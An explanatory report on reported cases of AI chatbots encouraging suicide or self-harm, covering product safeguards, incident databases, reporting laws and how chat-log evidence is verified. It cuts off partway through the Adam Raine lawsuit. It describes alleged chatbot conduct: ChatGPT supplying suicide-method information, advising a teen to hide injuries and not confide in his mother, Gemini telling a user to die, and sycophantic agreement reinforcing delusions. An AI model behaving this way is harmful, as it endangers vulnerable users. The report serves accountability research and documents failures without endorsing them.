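# Reported cases of AI chatbots encouraging suicide, giving dangerous drug or weapon information, and producing sexual content with users

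## Chat products, their safeguards and the evidence they leave

A Lebanese father is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that dark philosophical discussions with the chatbot led his 15-year-old son to suicide. The suit, whose claims are still unproven, is one of 33 coordinated cases against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

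This report covers cases in which AI chat products encouraged or assisted self-harm, gave dangerous instructions about medicines, drugs or weapons, or produced sexual content with users. The record of these cases is uneven, so much of the work is establishing what a chatbot wrote, how often such output occurs and whether it caused the harm that followed. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, and findahelpline.com lists services in other countries.

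### Assistants and companion apps

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, then on examples and ratings of good replies, until the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. A chatbot lets people exchange messages with such a model. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, usually with company instructions that the user never sees, and the model generates a reply one fragment at a time. The fragments are chosen partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Nobody at the company writes or approves the replies beforehand, so developers can make harmful replies rarer but can't remove them by editing a script.

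*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from persona-based companions such as Character.AI and Replika. Companies sell general-purpose systems for many tasks, from homework to computer code, whereas a companion app centres on an ongoing relationship with a character. According to Michael Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, companion apps are designed to encourage emotional attachment. Character.AI's users create or talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures. Replika's maker markets it as a personal "friend" or "partner" that remembers conversations, and users choose its appearance and personality.

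Companion apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users are younger. Character.AI, the largest companion app, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, while ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December of that year. In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 3% of US adults said they ever use Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Among adults under 30, 7% said they ever use Character.AI.

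Companies market companion apps and general assistants as different products, but many people also bring loneliness and despair to general assistants. OpenAI's position on this has been inconsistent. In a leaked strategy paper from January 2025, described by The Decoder, it treated "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That August, it wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention.

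### The safeguards

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, describes ChatGPT's safeguards layer by layer.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond supportively when a user writes about wanting to hurt themselves. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, it added a method called safe completions, which trains the model to give a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe. This training makes unsafe replies less likely, but unusual wording or an unusual setting can still produce them.

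Chat products therefore also use automatic filters. In ChatGPT, a classifier, which is a separate program, scores the model's replies for danger. The system blocks replies that score too high, with stricter settings for minors and people who have not logged in. Scoring users' messages serves other purposes. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI conceded that some content had slipped through because the classifier underestimated its severity. A lower blocking threshold would catch more of this content, but would presumably also block more harmless talk about grief, medicine or fiction.

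ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to findahelpline.com elsewhere. OpenAI built this referral into the model's behaviour, so it depends on the same kind of training as the refusal and can fail along with it. The company has since announced a trusted contact feature for adults, which notifies someone the user has chosen when the user may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described the feature in February as coming soon.

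Age checks are probably the weakest safeguard. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9-to-12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) puts the share who have used chatbots at 58%. ChatGPT works without an account, and in August 2025 its extra protections for under-18s applied only when OpenAI knew the user's age. In January 2026 OpenAI rolled out age prediction, which extends those protections to accounts that the company estimates probably belong to minors. Its parental controls, introduced in September 2025, send parents safety notifications but help only families that turn them on. In November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat.

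OpenAI used human review as a last resort, mainly for threats to other people, and relied mostly on automatic systems to protect suicidal users. When the system detects plans to harm others, a small team reads the conversation. The team can ban the account and may contact the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing the privacy of such conversations.

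### Long conversations, memory and flattery

Those automatic systems are weakest in long conversations, where distressed people may need them most. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who gets a hotline number after first mentioning suicidal intent, but many messages later gets an answer that violates the safeguards.

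The post gives no mechanism, but the way these models work suggests one. Every reply depends on both the training and the text of the conversation. In a first exchange there is little text, so trained habits dominate. After several hundred messages, the conversation is a long example of how the chatbot writes to this person, and the model tends to continue the pattern. If the two have traded bleak jokes about death for weeks, the model is less likely to respond with a sober referral to a crisis line. A model can also take in only so much text at once, so it may no longer have access to an early disclosure. And a filter that scores messages one by one can pass every message in a conversation whose direction is alarming.

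THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier chats makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain. A remembered nickname, shared joke or bleak theme can carry the pattern of one long conversation into the next. But retaining context can also protect users, such as someone who expresses suicidal intent on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday. OpenAI later applied this idea in safety summaries, which give the model safety-relevant context. It reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It still called risk that emerges only over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

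Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It arises because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly, and training on those ratings makes such replies more likely. Agreement can be dangerous for someone who believes that they are a burden to everyone or that they have a secret mission, though for most purposes it is merely irritating. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its GPT-4o model had sometimes fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

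Sycophancy and conversation length probably make each other worse, because each agreeing reply becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next one. On companion apps, sycophancy is partly deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues describe character platforms as engaging by design because they validate users' thinking and seldom challenge it.

OpenAI has worked on these problems. After an update in October 2025, it estimated that the new model was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, The Decoder reported. Whether that is good enough depends on how many such conversations there are and who measures the model's reliability.

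### Four kinds of evidence

The chat log, the stored text of a user's conversations, is the most direct evidence of a safeguard failure. A complete, dated log shows what the person typed and how the chatbot replied more reliably than any witness could. However, the public usually sees only excerpts, and whoever selected them had a reason for choosing those parts. Even a full log may omit the company's hidden instructions, the contents of the product's memory and the model version, and its only information about the rest of the person's life is what they chose to type.

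Many chat excerpts become public through court filings. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, can quote logs at length, but the plaintiff's lawyers write it to persuade, and no court has tested it at that stage. Tech Justice Law (2026), which acts for plaintiffs, announced three new complaints against OpenAI on October 16 and made all three available to readers. OpenAI said in its February 2026 update that people should reserve judgment because these cases involve circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings". That point is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. Later filings, sworn testimony and rulings carry more weight than a complaint, but few of the cases have reached that stage.

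Researchers and journalists can also produce evidence by posing as users, for instance as a depressed 14-year-old, and recording the replies. They control the wording, can repeat the test and can compare products on equal terms. The elicited replies show that a product can produce harmful output, but not that it harmed anyone. Short tests also miss failures that appear only after weeks of conversation. OpenAI now simulates extended mental-health conversations in its evaluations for much the same reason.

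Only the companies can count cases across all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That month, it also reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) a 65 to 80% cut in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. But OpenAI itself defined that behaviour, chose which results to publish and, as its technical addendum explains, used language models to grade the safety tests. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

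### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and at 1.2 billion by December. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause people to be counted more than once. Even if the true number is much lower, rare events involve many people. If the 0.15% rate from October 2025 still held, about 1.8 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

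In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults had used them for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 20% for medical advice. Pew also found that one in five adults under 30 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

Figures for young people range from 12% to nearly two-thirds. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reports the lowest, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure for a slightly older group. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* adds a large Canadian sample. The highest figure comes from The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that surveyed students at 21 schools and districts in its own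 programme.

| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 US teens, 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | 1,009 people in the US, 12–21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Nelson Voice | 39,761 Ontario pupils, grades 4–12, May 2025 to March 2026 | Help with feelings, or relationship advice | About 21% |
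| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
| The Jed Foundation | About 5,500 US students, October 2025 to April 2026 | Schoolwork, and also companionship or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

Much of the spread in these figures probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Emotional support" sounds like therapy, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin their grades may not think of it that way. It seems reasonable to estimate that between one in eight and one in five American teenagers deliberately seek help from chatbots. The share is rising, as RAND's figure was 13.1% a year earlier.

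Students who used AI when in distress were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to Jed Foundation data reported by OPB, though the foundation's research head cautioned that the data can't be used to establish which came first. Most of the young people in the RAND study who sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Of the children who use chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that one had shown them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had mentioned it to an adult they trusted.

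## What counts as an incident and who keeps the records

Incidents that users tell nobody about usually go unrecorded, whether the user is a child or an adult. Those that become known are recorded in court files, journalists' notes and a handful of databases. The people who keep these records disagree about what belongs in them, so any count of chatbot harms depends heavily on who compiled it.

### Two definitions

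The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard" in 2024. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD uses both definitions for its database of news reports, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

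The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, uses a looser definition. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, without requiring proof. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. They ask whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, editors consider whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which needn't be the only or main cause. The database classifies dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues".

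Editors look for reliance on a chatbot's reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury, or events that nearly ended in harm. A false or offensive reply does not qualify by itself. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the outcome, such as a sister stepping in before her brother acts on a chatbot's encouragement to kill himself. If a chatbot gives someone a hotline number and they call it, the safeguard worked as designed and there is usually nothing to record, so the database can't be used to work out how often safeguards succeed.

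### Three hard cases

If a researcher posing as a 14-year-old gets a chatbot to supply self-harm instructions, but no child receives them, the case looks like a "hazard" under the OECD's definitions. It would normally be an "issue" in the AI Incident Database, because Atherton and McGregor exclude model errors that occur only in testing.

How strictly a database defines an incident affects its count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Only three of its 86 research demonstrations involved a real consequence for a real party, compared with 87 of its 92 safety failures that no attacker had triggered. The overall share of records with real harm, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many of each kind the catalogue contains. Similarly, if a database files chatbot tests as incidents,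 its count rises when researchers run more tests.

A company statistic is harder to classify. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers more than a million people a week, but it identifies no specific event, and it describes users' suicidal thinking rather than anything ChatGPT did to them. By default, Atherton and McGregor exclude aggregate claims that editors can't break down into identifiable events, and the figure would count as a hazard at most under the OECD's wording. Leaving it out seems right for a catalogue of events, but the catalogue then lacks one of the most informative numbers on the subject.

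Families and companies may dispute a chatbot's role in a death. For example, a man with a long history of depression might talk to a chatbot for months and die by suicide. His family believes he would be alive without it, while the company says he was ill before he signed up. Editors at the AI Incident Database can't settle this from a news article and don't try to. They would record the death as an incident, put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the title, and keep that wording even after a settlement if the company admitted nothing. If the company admits the event itself, editors state that it happened but stay cautious about any harm or causation still in dispute. Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, they state the finding as fact.

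The OECD's definition of an incident does not include the word "alleged", so a strict reading would exclude a disputed death until somebody had established the cause. In practice, software labels cases from news coverage. One OECD record, *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action*, merges the claims of several families in the United States and Canada. Its title uses the word "Allege", but according to its AI-generated justification, the chatbots' use "directly led to significant harm" and the coverage documents harm that really happened. Anyone who cites only the label will present allegations as established fact.

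### How a case enters each database

A death in April may become news only in August, when the family sues. Someone who reads the article can submit it to the AI Incident Database through a web form, entering its web address, title, author, dates and full text. The submitter marks it as an incident or an issue and searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, an editor creates one. The editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then lists who built the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which products were involved. The editor lists harmed people first as a class, such as chatbot users, and names them only where the name is needed to understand the event.

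The editor dates the record to April, when the death occurred, not August. When the trial opens a year later, the editor adds the new articles to the same record, because a lawsuit or ruling is a later stage of the same event. This prevents one death from being counted more than once, but it also means that a year's total can keep rising long afterwards, as families come forward about earlier deaths.

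A small group of people sends in most of the cases. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database had received. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or translation tools to search more widely.

The OECD monitor uses a commercial service, Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the majority label. If two of its three articles look like hazards, for example, it becomes a hazard. Another model writes the title, summary, harm type and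 severity from three articles. The software then compares the summary with the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether any of them belong together. The OECD's documentation gives different figures for the number of new entries a day, ranging from ten to 30. It lists OpenAI models for every language-model step, which is a slight concern because so much of the news is about OpenAI.

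The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The April death could therefore produce one entry when the family sues, another when the company replies and a third when a newspaper publishes a long feature, unless the similarity check groups them together.

AIAAIC is an independent repository that began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Like the AI Incident Database, it is compiled by hand, but its scope is broader. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.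 A public controversy over a companion app's sexual content could therefore be included without an identified victim.

According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each by risk, cause and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents so that the team could compare language models with people. The experts' agreement with each other on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models matched or beat that score, but it is low and ten incidents is a very small sample, so the labels should be used with some caution.

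The other databases overlap too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. It did not remove duplicates across the three, so the 9,705 entries represent a smaller, unknown number of events.

### From 77 matches to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues searched two of these databases to count the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a US user sought support. They used a language model to find matching entries from 2024 and 2025, then inspected the results themselves.

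| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after clean-up | 1 | 3 |

Six of the 12 matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database concerned an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which testers elicited the harmful replies. The other three were composite narratives, which describe a general danger or statistic rather than one event: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

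Two of the three hard cases had been included, regardless of the current rules. The current guide dates from October 2026, and its exclusions are presumptions that editors may set aside. Including these cases greatly increased the totals. The researchers' script estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all of the 2025 figure came from the OpenAI statement and the persona assessment.

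The main problem in the OECD monitor was duplicate reports. Most of the 77 matches were reports of actual self-harm, reports of the lawsuits that followed, or composite narratives. After removing duplicates and composites, the researchers were left with one suicide in 2024 and three cases in 2025, involving four people.

The raw counts rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other. After the clean-up, both rose threefold, from one case to three in one database and from two to six in the other, but these are too few cases to be strong evidence of a trend. The databases also have different counts for 2025, although they draw on much of the same news. Mengesha and colleagues treat such counts as a lower bound. The true number must be much higher, since their separate estimate, based on company and survey figures, puts harmful conversations in the millions.

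### Lawyers, support groups, regulators and reporters

Law firms probably hold more detailed case files than any database. The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco outnumber the individual self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found, though the two sets cover different periods and not every lawsuit concerns a suicide. But firms choose their clients, and a firm that is paid only when it wins will want a serious injury, a defendant that can pay and a surviving chat log. Deaths are likely to meet these criteria more often than a difficult period that ended in recovery. Intake conversations are confidential, so the public sees only the claims that lawyers chose to file. A well-covered lawsuit can also bring in more clients by leading other families to look through a relative's phone.

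Support groups take people whom lawyers would turn away. The Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025 after a relative's breakdown, gathers accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Many describe delusions, and many of those affected survived, so the accounts help balance the court files. However, the group's members are self-selected, and outsiders usually can't check their accounts against a chat log.

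American consumers can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC does not verify complaints before recording them. WIRED obtained about 200 that mentioned ChatGPT, and reported in October 2025 that most were ordinary grievances, such as trouble with a subscription, while a handful alleged severe delusions or paranoia. Such complaints can reveal a type of harm that nobody was looking for, but they are of little use for measuring how common it is, because few people in a crisis think of writing to a trade regulator.

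The FTC can also demand information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency used its power to conduct studies, which it can do without suspecting a particular violation. The companies' answers could include internal figures that no outside database has, but such answers do not automatically become public.

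Journalists have produced some of the larger counts of individual cases. In November 2025 The New York Times reported nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Reporters can interview relatives and read logs, so their cases may be better checked than a database entry based on one article. But they also look for striking stories, and they find them through lawyers, support groups and online forums, so adding their totals to those from these other sources would count some people three or four times.

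### Who is missed

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel that a case must pass through to reach a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's rules. If half of all cases got through each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the end, and nothing suggests that most people's odds are that good.

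Harm is most likely to be recorded when it is sudden and dramatic, happens to an articulate English speaker with resources, and involves a well-known product. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet. Some of this must reflect ChatGPT's huge audience, but some probably reflects reporters' interest in ChatGPT. A small companion app could do a good deal of damage before anyone wrote about it.

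Cases involving people without lawyers are less likely to be recorded, because a private loss often becomes news through a complaint filed in court. Cases involving non-English speakers can be missed at several stages. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AI Incident Database. Automated reading may add to the problem. When Popchanovska and colleagues checked a language model's summaries of companies' responses to incidents, they found that the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

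Non-fatal harm is also hard to see because it can leave few records. After a death, police visit, relatives go through the phone, and there may be an inquest. If a teenager self-harms after a conversation with a chatbot and then recovers, the only record may be a note in a confidential medical file. Shame also discourages people from reporting sexual content, and parents have good reason not to give a reporter their child's name or messages. The Common Sense Media survey found that most children who see something wrong on a chatbot tell no trusted adult. The short list of sexual cases therefore doesn't show that they are rare.

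The share of incidents that get reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public attention to AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while growing familiarity makes each new case less newsworthy. The paper guesses that the second effect, which leads to underreporting, is much stronger. The tenth lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide will get less coverage than the first, so the number of reported cases could stay flat while the number of actual cases rises.

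### What companies must report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered, whereas companies can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. A legal duty to report incidents could bypass most of the steps through which a case now reaches a public database. Several laws now impose such a duty, but they cover few of the cases in this field.

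| Law | Who reports | What they report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish |
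| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as SB 53 | No duty to publish |
| California SB 243, from July 1, 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | The state posts data online |

Most of the documented cases are American and so fall outside the EU's jurisdiction. Within the EU, the AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but not ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Article 55 might require a report of a death linked to one of the most powerful general assistants, but only from the company that provides the model. A company whose companion app runs on another company's model would not have to report under it. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that any common-sense reading would include.

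SB 53 and the RAISE Act address harm on the scale of a disaster, so they do not cover one teenager's suicide, or one person's poisoning after bad advice about medicines, however clear the chatbot's part in it. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

California's SB 243 comes closest to the subject. The California Assembly's summary defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions, with several exemptions. This definition plainly fits Replika, but whether it fits ChatGPT will depend on how regulators and courts read the exemptions. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to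 a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from the reports on its website, according to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, an analysis by the US law firm Epstein Becker Green.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular independent audits. The remaining requirement is to report the number of referrals, which are occasions when a safeguard worked. An operator whose software misses half of its suicidal users will report fewer referrals than a similar competitor that catches nearly all of them, so its users will appear less troubled. The reports need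 not cover sexual content, drugs or weapons.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Until the first SB 243 reports arrive, outsiders who want to know what happened in a particular user's chats with a companion app will still depend on a family, lawyer or reporter who has the log.

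## How a reported case is checked

Even when the chat log is available, someone still has to check the case. "Verified" can mean that a reporter saw a screenshot, that the company admitted its chatbot wrote the message, or that a coroner ruled on a death. Five questions need separate answers, because a case may have strong evidence on one and none on another: whether the text is authentic, whether it is complete, which product and model produced it, what happened to the person, and who has independently examined the evidence.

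### Five questions

A screenshot is the weakest evidence that a chatbot wrote something. Anyone can change the words on a web page before taking the picture, or crop out the message that prompted the reply. An account export, the file of stored chats that a user can download, covers far more, but its owner could edit it. Police who copy a phone with forensic tools normally record how and when they did it, which makes later tampering easier to spot. A public share link opens the conversation on the company's website, where the user can't rewrite the replies. Logs that the company hands over in court come from its servers, and the other side can compare them with the chats on the phone. If the company admits that its product wrote the text, there is little reason to doubt it, since the company has every reason to expose a fake.

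A genuine transcript may still be incomplete. A share link leaves out the user's other chats, and an export leaves out chats the user has deleted. A police search of the user's device can find notes, web searches and messages to friends that no chatbot company holds. The fullest record therefore combines the contents of the device with the company's logs, including the chatbot's hidden instructions and filter scores.

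It is usually easy to tell which product was involved but harder to tell which model, because companies replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or appearance. The company's logs are the best evidence of which model was in use. Identifying the model matters most when a company says it has fixed the problem, because outsiders can't test that claim without knowing which model failed.

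Chat text is poor evidence of what happened to the person. People write that they have done things they haven't done, and a conversation can stop because someone fell asleep. A coroner or the police can establish from physical evidence that a person died and how, but they seldom have to decide whether a chatbot contributed. In one medical case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Even if a chat log contained that schedule, it wouldn't establish what she took.

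The people who know most about a case tend to be the least independent, because they have the most at stake in it. A judgment after a trial is the best evidence, because each side has had the chance to challenge the other's evidence. But a judgment resolves only the legal questions before the court, and a settlement usually leaves even those open. Without a judgment, a report by a journalist who has read the whole chat log is a reasonable substitute.

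| Question | Strongest evidence | Partial evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text authentic? | Company admission, logs produced in court, public share link | Police device search, account export | Screenshot |
| Is it complete? | Logs produced in court, compared with a police device search | Account export | Share link, screenshot |
| Which product and model? | Logs produced in court, company admission | Account export | Share link or screenshot, which may show only the product |
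| What happened to the person? | Coroner's or police finding | Judgment, company admission | Chat text in any form |
| Who has examined it independently? | Judgment after a trial | Coroner's or police finding, reporter with the full log | Company admission, complaint |

### The Gemini message of November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the difficulties ageing adults face, with his sister Sumedha sitting next to him. About 20 questions into an ordinary exchange, Gemini produced a paragraph that called him a burden on society and ended with a plea that he die. Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him "for more than a day" (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*).

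The text was unusually easy to check. The siblings' account was backed by screenshots and by a Reddit post that linked directly to the conversation, as PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reported. Anyone could open the conversation on Google's site and see that the reply had little to do with the questions before it. Google then acknowledged the message, giving CBS News and Sky News the same statement, according to Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*. The company called the reply "non-sensical", accepted that it broke Google's policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

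That shows the message is authentic, but not why Gemini produced it. Some forum users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied, and Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about whether that was possible. PPC Land reported that other people then experimented with Gemini and got further hostile replies, and that in one follow-up all three of its drafts were harmful before it gave a crisis message. These experiments make a simple forgery even less likely, but they can't show what caused the original reply, partly because at least some of them continued from a conversation that had already turned hostile.

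Google did not name the model version in its statement. No injury followed, but Sumedha Reddy worried about how such a message could affect someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* includes the link to the conversation but has "Allegedly" in its title. That seems too cautious, since Google has admitted the message, and the editors could drop the word under Atherton and McGregor's current guide.

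### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. His death is certain, but the meaning of those conversations is in dispute. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death and negligence. They expanded their claims that October in a *First Amended Complaint*. The account that follows is their allegation except where OpenAI has agreed with it.

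Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was writing that he was lonely and had felt nothing after his dog and grandmother died. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. The family says the model was GPT-4o.

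The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam technical information about several suicide methods. In March and early April he told it about four attempts, and he sent photographs of his injuries after two of them. ChatGPT suggested how to hide the marks from one attempt. After another, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention, but a few hours later it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother for now. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

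According to the complaint, in April ChatGPT discussed his plans as if they were literature and offered to help him write a letter to his parents. On the last night, it answered a technical question about his preparations. His mother found his body a few hours later.

The family also alleges that OpenAI had ample warning. The company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The October complaint added a claim, reported by Ostrovsky (2025) in TIME, that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on self-harm conversations before Adam died. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with an instruction to stay in them and let users feel heard. They allege that in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed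 content and told the model to take extra care. The family's *News Alert* (2025) describes the new claim as a shift in the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

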